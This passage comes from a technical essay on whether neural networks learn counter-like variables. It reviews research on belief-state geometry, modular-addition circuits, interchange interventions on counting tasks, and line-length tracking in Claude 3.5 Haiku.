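| ba | none | beyond repair |

After *k* *a*'s, the state means both "*k* *a*'s unmatched" and "*k* *b*'s still needed". If the model writes such strings instead of judging them, the second reading directly describes its output, because it has at least *k* *b*'s left to write. The variable goes up and down by one like a loop counter, but it counts tokens. The table also shows that the machine does not need to keep the total number of *a*'s, since "aaab" and "aaaabb" both leave two unmatched.

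The theorem shows that any machine that reads its input once from left to right must make these distinctions, but how it stores them depends on its design or training.

### Belief states in transformers

The definition also applies to language models, which predict tokens rather than answer yes or no, if we call two texts equivalent when every continuation has the same probability after either one. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) defines the "canonical states" of a process this way. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that began with the study of chaotic systems. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a parallel line of work in reinforcement learning, which also came to define a state by what it predicts.

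Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such states in small trained transformers. Their training text came from *hidden Markov models*, processes that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is the *belief state*. When the observer sees token *x*, it changes to

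η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of each move that emits *x*, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their processes repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer who doesn't know where the cycle stands sees "01". The random bit must come next, because "01" fits only one position in the cycle. If the observer sees "10" instead, either bit is equally likely to have been the random one. In both situations, the next bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01", but has only a 25 per cent chance of being 0 if the observer saw "10". An observer who kept only the probabilities for the next bit could not tell the two situations apart.

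Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a different process, which has three hidden states and whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the correct belief state, and the map reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map's outputs all collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

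A harder test used a process that emits two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The transformer's activations separated these states, which they should not do if it stored only next-token predictions. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

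Theory alone does not guarantee that transformers represent belief states linearly, so the fact that trained ones do is a finding about training. A recurrent network carries one state from token to token, so that state has to hold everything about the past that matters for the future. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens through attention, and might work out each prediction afresh. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-bits-and-a-comparison task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

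Researchers have since studied how transformers compute and arrange their belief states. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, give evidence that attention heads carry out a partial, parallel version of the updating rule, which changes the geometry in calculable ways. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, mixed five independent processes into one stream of tokens. A single belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 and lose no information, so either arrangement allows the same predictions. The trained transformers used about 10 dimensions, and larger models with room for all 242 gave similar results.

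The most direct evidence from large models comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed, and trained linear probes to recover the belief states. At the best layer, the probes reached an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model. Replacing the belief state in the activations with a different one moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, mostly when the replacement was made in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not produce this shift towards the target. But a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and the researchers could not rule out that these account for the whole effect on the output. They had also picked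 processes with low randomness and distinctive belief states.

There is little evidence of belief states in ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one group of latents for which both prediction and intervention results favour a belief-state interpretation. It also warns that several latents can look like a belief state when each only covers a different range of one contextual variable.

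If belief states are common, that supports the catalogue view less than one might expect. A belief state has a meaning in terms of past and future tokens, but in the fractal case, stating it could require the whole history. Its shortest description is something like "the probability that the process is in its second state", which refers to whatever produced the text rather than to anything in it. Shai and colleagues also expect no simple match between belief states and features, since one belief state may involve several features and one feature may occur in several belief states.

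### Where the theorem stops

The theorem is about a state that separates input already read from input still to come. There is no such separation inside a forward pass, because a network that has run 10 of its 40 layers already has the whole input.

The definition still applies at that point, but it constrains the activations very little. The only continuation left is the empty one, so two inputs are equivalent whenever they lead to the same output. The activations after layer 10 therefore only have to differ between inputs whose outputs differ. (This step is an inference from how the theorem is stated. Neither the theorem nor the work on belief states contains it.) In the modulo-7 program, with *x* between 1 and 6, there are six possible outputs, so six distinguishable patterns of activation would be enough at any layer, and none of them has to record how many multiplications are complete.

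Language models complicate this argument slightly because later positions can use the activations at earlier ones, so activations in the middle of a text can affect predictions of later tokens as well as the next one. The argument applies to the steps that lead from the last token of a question to the first token of an answer.

The modulo-7 task doesn't require a counter even when the input arrives as a stream. Suppose the machine reads *x* and then *n* tick marks, and has to give the result whenever the ticks end. It can multiply a running value *v* by 3 at each tick and store nothing else. If it starts from 2 and reads one tick, it holds 6, just as if it had started from 6 and read none. Every continuation gives the same results in both cases, so the smallest machine uses one state for both, and that state doesn't record how many ticks have been read.

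### The same output without a counter

The modulo-7 program needs *i* because it multiplies by 3 one step at a time. Repeated squaring, a standard way to compute large powers, takes another route. For *x* = 2 and *n* = 5, all modulo 7:

- 3¹ = 3
- 3² = 3 × 3 = 2
- 3⁴ = 2 × 2 = 4
- 3⁵ = 3⁴ × 3 = 4 × 3 = 5
- 2 × 3⁵ = 2 × 5 = 3

The output is still 3, but no variable went from 0 to 5 during the computation. With *n* = 300, repeated squaring needs 12 multiplications where the original program needs 300. A program that uses repeated squaring may still store which binary digit of *n* it has reached, and 300 has nine binary digits. A network could process each digit in a separate layer, and then it would not need to store that position either.

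Another shortcut uses the fact that 3⁶ = 729 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Multiplying by 3 six times therefore leaves the result modulo 7 unchanged, so only *n* modulo 6 matters. For *n* = 300 this is 0, so the output equals *x*. A network could reduce *n* modulo 6 and look up the answer in a table with 36 entries.

A network could even turn multiplication modulo 7 into addition. Every *x* from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7 (for example, 2 is 3²), and multiplying powers of 3 adds their exponents. With *x* = 2 and *n* = 5, the exponents 2 and 5 add up to 7, which is 1 modulo 6, so the answer is 3¹, or 3.

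All these procedures give the same output for every input, so correct answers don't require a counter, and testing the outputs can't reveal which procedure is used. Timing could distinguish the programs, since the original takes longer when *n* is larger, but it wouldn't help with an ordinary transformer, which runs the same number of layers whatever *n* is. The arithmetic is standard, and its application to networks is an inference.

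### Recoding the counter

Even if a computation keeps a count, its input-output behaviour doesn't determine which numbers represent the count, as we saw with the version of the modulo-7 program that counts down.

In place of *i*, the program can store *j* = σ(*i*) for any one-to-one code σ, provided that it changes wherever it writes or reads the counter:

| | Original program | Recoded program |
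|---|---|---|
| Start | *i* = 0 | *j* = σ(0) |
| After each multiplication | replace *i* by *i* + 1 | replace *j* by σ(σ⁻¹(*j*) + 1) |
| Stop when | *i* = *n* | σ⁻¹(*j*) = *n* |

The code may be as scrambled as one likes. If it turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 3, 0, 5, 1, 4, 2, the stored number no longer rises from step to step, yet it does the same job. Networks allow similar changes. If a layer multiplies a stored vector **h** by a matrix *W*, then for any invertible matrix *A*

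*W***h** = (*WA*⁻¹)(*A***h**),

so a network that stores *A***h** and reads it with *WA*⁻¹ arrives at the same result.

Recoding preserves much more of the idea of a counter than repeated squaring does. The recoded program still has a value that depends only on the number of steps taken, and whether the program stops still depends on that value. If an experimenter paused it after two steps and copied in the value from after four, the output would still change from 3 to 5, and the experimenter would not need to know the code. Repeated squaring has no such value to copy. This comparison is also an inference from the example, but it suggests that describing a variable by its role captures what stays the same when the numbers change.

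### Networks that learned modular addition

Researchers have trained many small networks to add two numbers modulo a fixed number, so there is evidence about how much the internal variables vary when the answers are the same. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute *a* + *b* modulo 113. They found that it turns each number into waves, sin(*w*ₖ*a*) and cos(*w*ₖ*a*), with *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is the frequency: as *a* runs from 0 to 113, the wave completes *k* cycles. The network then combines the waves for *a* and *b* with the identity

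cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

and its counterpart for the sine. The score of each possible answer *c* is approximately a weighted sum of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the frequencies in use. Every term reaches its maximum when *c* is the correct answer, while for wrong answers the waves largely cancel. This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

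Training the same architecture from four other random starting points produced the same kind of procedure with different frequencies:

| Training run | Frequencies in use |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

In each run, removing these frequencies made the network worse than chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. The network therefore computes with these waves, but someone who knew only that it adds correctly could not have identified them.

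The change of frequency is an example of recoding. Multiplying every number by 14 modulo 113 is one-to-one and preserves sums, since 14(*a* + *b*) = 14*a* + 14*b*. A wave of frequency 14 is therefore a wave of frequency 1 on relabelled numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses such relabelling to compare neurons from different networks. Relabelling does not make whole networks match exactly, because they use different numbers of frequencies and give somewhat different scores to wrong answers.

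A recurrent network illustrates both sides of the theorem. If it reads *a* before *b*, its input-output behaviour requires its state after *a* to differ for every value of *a*, because each value leads to a different sum. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that such a network also stores its numbers as waves at a few frequencies, which its behaviour does not require.

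Each of these waves can be described in terms of the input. For example, "where *a* falls in a cycle of about eight numbers" describes frequency 14 quite well. The networks are relevant here because they show that training does not settle what the arithmetic leaves open.

### Different algorithms or one?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can differ by more than their frequencies. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Both placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention appeared to use what they call the *Clock* algorithm, which adds the two angles, much as a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The other used what they call the *Pizza* algorithm, which averages the two points to give a point inside the circle, then works out which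 "slice" that point falls in.

Averaging has a weakness that adding angles does not. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza formula for the score therefore has an extra factor,

|cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The constant-attention network showed this pattern. Restricted to one circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly, and with three circles 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues also defined a score, *distance irrelevance*, for how little the correct answer's score depends on *a* − *b*. It was 0.85 for the Clock network and 0.17 for the Pizza network.

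If this account is right, no one-to-one code connects the two networks' variables, because an average retains some information about the difference between *a* and *b* that the sum of the angles discards.

McCracken and colleagues later argued that the difference is less deep, because Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler feed-forward networks all carry out one abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number modulo 91 is fixed by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, the neurons of each frequency in the networks narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and a handful of frequencies together single it out. They compare this algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, so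 the Clock and the Pizza can still be different ways to carry it out.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the two designs learn different circuits. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of trained networks, treating neurons with the same frequency as one group. The inputs formed nearly the same disc with ordinary attention as with constant attention, even in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Adding two points on a circle produces this shape. In a design that keeps the two numbers side by side instead of adding them, the inputs formed a torus (the surface of a ring), and the disc is a flattened version of this torus. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

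*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), however, reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its networks, which points to the Clock algorithm in every one. It also shows that a good fit is weak evidence for either algorithm, because the Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variation in artificial Pizza scores, and vice versa. But distance irrelevance measures a property of the final scores, and the disc appears earlier in the network, so the high values may be compatible with the disc.

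*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks that combine many waves by what is in effect a majority vote. In the two-layer networks of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), the neurons spread evenly over all possible frequencies. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that feed-forward networks can learn weights that differ in form from the smooth waves in earlier reports, and approximated these weights partly with square waves.

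Whether all these networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. "It adds modulo 59" fits every network that gives the right answers but includes no internal variable, while a list of frequencies fits only a single training run. The remainder-theorem account has an intermediate level of detail, and McCracken and colleagues could support it only by examining neurons, because the networks all give the same answers. A claim that a network counts its own steps would need the same kind of evidence.

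## Counters in small trained networks

Training produces counters in some small networks. Researchers can check this on tasks simple enough that they can list the possible programs beforehand and test each one against the network. The counters they have found this way count tokens.

### Line lengths and matching letters

The early evidence comes from the *long short-term memory network* (LSTM), a recurrent network common in language processing before transformers. Its state includes memory cells, each holding one number. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One cell took a high value at the start of each line, which then fell slowly with each character until the line ended. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, or became more active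 as the code's indentation increased. Karpathy and colleagues found these cells by colouring the text according to each cell's value. The colouring shows that the first cell follows line length, but they did not change the cell's value to test whether the network relied on it.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explained why an LSTM can count so easily. When it reads token *t*, each cell changes to

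*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ.

The gates *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change *g* lies between −1 and 1. All three depend on the token and the previous state. If both gates are 1, and *g* is +1 for every *a* and −1 for every *b*, the cell holds the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s. The formula sets no upper limit on the cell's value.

The *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a simpler design, has a different rule:

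*h*ₜ = *z*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *z*ₜ)*g*ₜ.

A GRU updates each hidden value to a weighted average of the old value and a candidate value between −1 and 1, so the result never leaves that range. With finite precision, the range contains only a limited number of distinct values. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines, which cannot check whether the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s match in strings of every length.

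Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with only 10 units, to recognise *n* *a*'s followed by *n* *b*'s, with *n* up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to *n* = 256. Beyond that it began to require an extra *b* because its gates were not quite fully open. For example, a cell might rise by 0.99 for each *a* but fall by only 0.98 for each *b*. The GRU accepted one *b* too many once *n* exceeded 38. Plots of the LSTM's cells, which are again correlational evidence, showed one climbing and then descending, while the GRU had no clear counting unit.

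### One task, three programs

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested for counters by intervention. Their networks read a row of demonstration tokens and a trigger token, then had to write the same number of response tokens followed by an end marker. After "D D D T", for example, the correct continuation is "R R R" and the end marker. The number of demonstration tokens ranged from 1 to 20, with 4, 9, 14 and 17 left out of training to test whether the networks generalised. The networks learned only by predicting the next token, and nothing in the training text named a number.

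The task had several versions. The mixed-symbol version used three different symbols in random order for the demonstration, while the same-symbol version used one symbol for both the demonstration and the response. Grant and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two-layer transformers, usually five of each, and analysed those that answered more than 99 per cent of trials correctly.

They wrote down three programs that solve the task. The table follows each program's variables through a sequence with three demonstration tokens:

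| Token just read | D | D | D | T | R | R | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Up-Down*: count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *Up-Up*: demonstration count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *Up-Up*: response count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Context*: value of this token | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The Up-Down program stops when its count returns to 0, and the Up-Up program stops when its two counts are equal. Both also use a variable called the phase to record whether the trigger has appeared. The Context program adds up the values of all the tokens in the sequence again at every step, instead of keeping a running total, and stops when the sum is 0.

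### Distributed alignment search

To find out which program a network uses, one has to know where in its state a variable might be. The difficulty is that a variable may lie along a direction that no single neuron represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates this with a network that computes "*p* and *q*" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold approximately

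0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*,

and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose the first neuron stood for *p*. Then copying its value from the run on *p* = 1, *q* = 1 into the run on *p* = 0, *q* = 1 should give "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The two neurons hold *p* and *q* after a rotation by 20 degrees. If we rotate both vectors back, swap the coordinate for *p*, and rotate the result forward again, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. The sum is now 1.88, and the output is "true".

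In that example the angle is known. *Distributed alignment search* learns the rotation from data, and Grant and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. They chose a variable from one of the programs, such as the Up-Down count.
2. They ran the network on two sequences, a *source* and a *target*, and stopped each run at a random point.
3. They multiplied both state vectors by a rotation matrix *Q*, replaced some coordinates of the target with those of the source, and rotated back.
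4. They let the target run continue from the new state and compared its output with what the program would write after the same swap.
5. They adjusted *Q* by gradient descent to bring the two outputs closer together, using 10,000 such swaps.
6. They scored the finished rotation on swaps it had not seen.

In symbols, the new state is

**h**ₙₑᵥᵥ = *Q*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Q***h**<sub>target</sub> + *DQ***h**<sub>source</sub>],

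where *I* is the identity matrix and the matrix *D* picks out the coordinates to replace, either 16 or half of them in most experiments. A trial counts as correct only if the network gets every token right up to and including the end marker, apart from demonstration symbols that are random anyway.

The programs would give different results for the same pair of runs. Suppose the source has read "D D D" and the target has read "D T R", so the target is about to end. If the network keeps a single count, moving the source's count of 3 into the target should make the target write three more response tokens. If the network keeps two counts and only the demonstration count is moved, the target should write two more, because it has already written one.

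*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher starts with a program and then looks for its variables in the network. The search can therefore only test for variables that somebody has thought of.

### One count in the recurrent networks

These are the accuracies in the mixed-symbol version, in per cent. A dash means that Grant and colleagues report no result.

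| Network | Up-Down: count | Up-Up: demonstration count | Up-Up: response count | Context: token value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.3 | 54.2 | 53.7 | – |
| GRU | 94.6 | 48.1 | 41.7 | – |
| Transformer with position information | 12.7 | – | – | 80.0 |
| Transformer without position information | 11.1 | – | – | 88.2 |

The LSTMs and GRUs carry one number that rises during the demonstration and falls during the response. Swapping in a different value changes how many tokens they produce, almost always by the predicted amount. The GRU can count this way despite its limited range because it has to distinguish only about 20 values.

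A subspace can score highly as a single variable even when it is made up of separate representations. In the paper that introduced the search, a subspace of a language model behaved exactly like the relation "this word entails that one", but it consisted of separate representations of the two words. The count might similarly consist of two totals, one for each kind of token, but the much lower scores for the Up-Up program make this unlikely.

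In the same-symbol version, LSTMs still scored 95.8 per cent for the Up-Down count, but GRUs scored only 37.0 per cent, although they solved the task just as well. Grant and colleagues plotted the states of one such GRU. During the demonstration, the state moved along a line. At the trigger, it jumped to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the number of demonstration tokens. This resembles a program that always covers a distance of 20 during the response. After four demonstration tokens, it would advance by 5 for each response token, and after ten, by 2. A rotation that aligned the GRU with this program reached only 58.1 per cent, so the program is at best a rough description of the GRU.

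The GRUs looked simple again when Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation, which keeps all directions at right angles, with linear maps that can also stretch and skew the space. With these maps, the same-symbol GRUs scored 99.1 per cent for the Up-Down count, but they also scored 97.4 and 98.1 per cent for the two Up-Up counts, so two different programs fitted the same networks. The Up-Down count is the difference between the Up-Up counts, and a skewed map can express one variable as a combination of others. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that one can recover a count variable from the state and use it to control the output, not that these GRUs have a distinct count variable.

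### Correlated neurons and graded numbers

In an LSTM with a state of 20 numbers, two neurons rose and fell closely with the count. When Grant and colleagues copied the values of both neurons from the source to the target, the network behaved as the Up-Down program predicts in 39.9 per cent of trials. Its mistakes followed no pattern, such as always being off by one. In the same network, copying the value along one direction spread over many neurons, which they found with a linear map, raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. The two neurons carry part of the count, but the network also relies on others. Karpathy and colleagues' line-length cell might likewise be one part of a larger representation.

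Unlike the integer variables of a program, the counters are also *graded*. In the GRUs, a swap failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Replacing 3 with 4 usually worked better than replacing 3 with 15. If the network stored each number as a separate symbol, one would expect errors to be equally common for all pairs. People show similar size and distance effects when they compare numbers. Training may cause these effects in the networks, since every long sequence passes through the small numbers but few sequences reach the large ones. The swaps used to train the rotation also contained more small numbers, so some of the effect may come from how the rotation was trained and not from the network.

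Larger GRUs matched the Up-Down program better than smaller ones. During training, interchange accuracy for the count rose at about the same time as task accuracy. If the networks had first memorised a separate response for each number and merged these later, the count should have appeared after task accuracy rose.

### How the transformers manage without a running count

The transformers' scores for the Up-Down count are close to what a swap with no effect would achieve. Such a swap would succeed only when the source and the target already had the same count, which I roughly calculate to be about 8 per cent of pairs under the sampling that Grant and colleagues describe.

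In a cruder test that needs no rotation, they replaced the first layer's whole output vector at the latest response token with one from another sequence. The transformers have only two layers, so a running count to be updated at the next token would have to be in this vector. In 96.4 per cent of trials with the position-aware transformers, the replacement did not change the later output.

Swapping the value of a token worked much better. Suppose the target transformer has read "D D D T R R" and has one response token left to write. Giving the last R the value of a D changes its contribution from −1 to +1, which raises the sum by 2, so the transformer should write three more tokens instead of one. These swaps succeeded in 88.2 per cent of trials for transformers without position information and 80.0 per cent for those with it. The position-aware transformers seem to have relied partly on a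 shortcut, because the position of the trigger reveals the number of demonstration tokens. Grant and colleagues broke this link by scattering meaningless tokens through the demonstration, and swaps in new transformers then succeeded in 93.5 per cent of trials.

An attention block can do this sum in one step. It takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. If all weights are equal, and if *d* demonstration tokens contribute +1 each and *r* response tokens −1 each, the average is

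(*d* − *r*)/(*d* + *r*),

which is 0 exactly when the numbers match. Grant and colleagues tested this idea on a one-layer transformer without position information and a simplified form of the task. By adding or removing one token's contribution inside the attention block, they moved the end marker to the predicted place every time.

They also prove that a transformer needs at least *t* layers to carry a running state through *t* tokens. The proof assumes each state can only come from the previous token's state, so information advances one token per layer. The proof does not apply to a sum over all tokens at once, so a single layer is enough for this task.

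The LSTMs and the transformers therefore give the same answers, but only the LSTMs carry a count from token to token. This difference is consistent with the Myhill–Nerode argument, since a transformer can look at the earlier tokens again. Even the LSTMs' count can be interpreted in terms of either the input or the output, like the count of unmatched *a*'s. These networks show that training can create a stored number that nobody labelled, but not that it creates the kind of variable Smith meant.

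### Programs extracted from recurrent networks

Grant and colleagues had to supply the candidate programs themselves, whereas Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to extract the program from the network automatically. They trained recurrent networks on 62 small tasks, looking for the smallest network that solved each one. They then simplified each network's weights without changing its behaviour and grouped its states into clusters. If the clusters formed a regular grid, they gave each cluster integer coordinates. Otherwise, they tried to label the clusters with bits. They then searched for short formulas linking each state to the next and wrote these as Python code, which was fully correct on 32 of the tasks.

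When the network added two binary numbers, its states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits. One bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry, so the network had learned the addition method taught in school. The carry does not appear in the answer at that position, but it corresponds to something in the input, namely whether the digits read so far have overflowed.

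Another network kept a running total of the numbers it read. Slightly shortened, its code is:

```
a = 884
for i in range(10):
    a = a - s[i]
    y = 884 - a
```

Here `s` is the list of input numbers and `y` is the total so far. The stored variable `a` starts at 884 and goes down, which recodes the obvious program that starts at 0 and goes up. The number 884 corresponds to nothing in the task. Michaud and colleagues point out that one can shift the zero of such a grid and still describe the same states.

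The code also contains a loop counter, `i`, that has no counterpart in the network. It comes from the ready-made template into which Michaud and colleagues insert their formulas. The template's loop represents the ordinary software that feeds the network one number at a time and stops when the list ends.

Grant and colleagues describe the work of Michaud and colleagues as producing programs that are sufficient for a network's behaviour, without relating them to its internal mechanisms. That seems too strict, because the code's variables come from the network's own states. Michaud and colleagues did not swap those states between runs, however, so the evidence that the original network uses the variables this way is less direct. Their method also failed on some tasks that involve counting, such as tallying even numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. It assumes that a network moves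 between clearly separate states, and it failed where noise blurred them or where the network stored a continuous quantity.

### What would count as an iteration counter

One of the 62 tasks comes close to requiring an iteration counter. The network reads a string of bits and outputs whether it has read an odd or even number of them, regardless of their values. The smallest network that succeeded has a single number as its state. Because the answer must alternate at every step, this number has to record whether the network has taken an odd or even number of steps. But the network reads one bit per step and immediately outputs whether the count is odd or even, so the variable corresponds to something in both the input and the output.

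The same problem affects every recurrent network that takes one step per token. Adding meaningless tokens, as in Grant and colleagues' transformer experiments, can show whether a network counts demonstration tokens or all steps. But it cannot rule out that the counter corresponds to something in the input, because a count of all steps is still the network's position in the text.

A clearer test would need steps at which the network receives no token. Suppose a recurrent network reads *x* and *n* from the modulo-7 problem, then keeps updating its state without further input until it outputs a stop signal. An iteration counter in this network would be a part of the state that changes by one unit at each of these updates, regardless of *x*. It might count up from 0 or down from *n*.

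The decisive experiment would be to repeat the swap from the modulo-7 program in the network, inserting the count from a later update and leaving the running value unchanged. If the count controls the loop, the network should finish early and give the same output as the program does after the swap. Recording how many updates the network takes for each *n* would also help. If that number did not grow with *n*, the network would probably have learned a shortcut and might have no count.

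## Counters in large language models

Large language models learn to count without being given a counting task, because predicting ordinary text often requires it. Source code, emails and scanned articles usually break their lines at a fixed width, so a model has to track the length of a line to predict where it will break. Researchers have traced this line-length counter in detail, along with a related one that counts down to the end of a sentence. In other cases, researchers can read a count from a model's activations even though the model's answer is wrong.

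### Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. A language model receives only tokens, not the number of characters in each token or the width of the page. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. It doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break.

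To study this systematically, they removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. They then searched for the quantities behind these predictions with a dictionary of 10 million latents, from a method related to the SAE. (They call the latents "features".) The model uses four quantities:

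| Quantity | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Character count | Characters since the last line break |
| Line width | Length of the earlier lines |
| Characters remaining | Line width minus character count |
| Length of the next word | Characters in the word the model is about to write |

Ten latents follow the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Two or three are usually active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the token's position in the line.

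Gurnee and colleagues also describe the same count as a single variable. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with that count. The 150 averages form a curve that twists somewhat like a helix, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. In this description, the variable's value is a position along the curve. The two descriptions agree closely, because rebuilding the residual stream from the ten latents alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

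Researchers can find the latents without knowing what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried using only probes and interventions, but made little progress, partly because they trained probes for quantities that the model does not store cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. The curve is a simpler description than the latents because it replaces ten of them and all their interactions with one variable. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with the separate pieces a "complexity tax". But they could draw the curve only after they knew that the variable was a character count.

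### Why the count lies on a curve

Storing the count as a distance along one direction would be a more obvious design, but it would have two disadvantages for the model. A linear probe does seem to support this design, since it predicts the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an *R*² of 0.985.

To distinguish 41 from 42 reliably, a language model needs some minimum distance between the vectors for neighbouring counts. If 150 counts lay on a straight line, the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. A transformer repeatedly rescales its vectors, which shrinks such differences and makes neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. Giving each count its own direction would solve this but use up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and the neighbours apart, but it causes some interference.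 As two counts get further apart, their vectors become less similar, then slightly more similar again, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call "ringing".

Storing the count along a straight line would also make it hard to compare with the line width. The model makes this comparison in its attention blocks, which consist of several *heads* each. A head computes one vector from the current token (the query) and one from each earlier token (the key), and takes more information from tokens whose key has a large dot product with the query. Haiku stores the line width at the line-break tokens. If the width and the count were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them. Ten characters in a line of 15 would give 150, and 100 characters in a line of 150 would give 15,000, although the first line has 5 characters left and the second has 50.

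A circle already solves this problem. As a simplified example, put the count *i* at an angle of 2*i* degrees and the width *k* at 2*k* degrees, and let the head turn the count forward by *ε* characters before comparing them. The dot product is then

cos(2° × (*k* − *i* − *ε*)),

which is largest when exactly *ε* characters remain, whatever the line width. With *ε* = 8, it is 1 for 42 characters in a line of 50 and also for 92 in a line of 100, but 0.72 for 20 in a line of 50. The real curve's extra bends make the peak narrower.

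Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the count in this way and called them *boundary heads*. The model needs several with different offsets because a single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of three heads distinguishes all the relevant values. In later layers, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

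### Changing the character count

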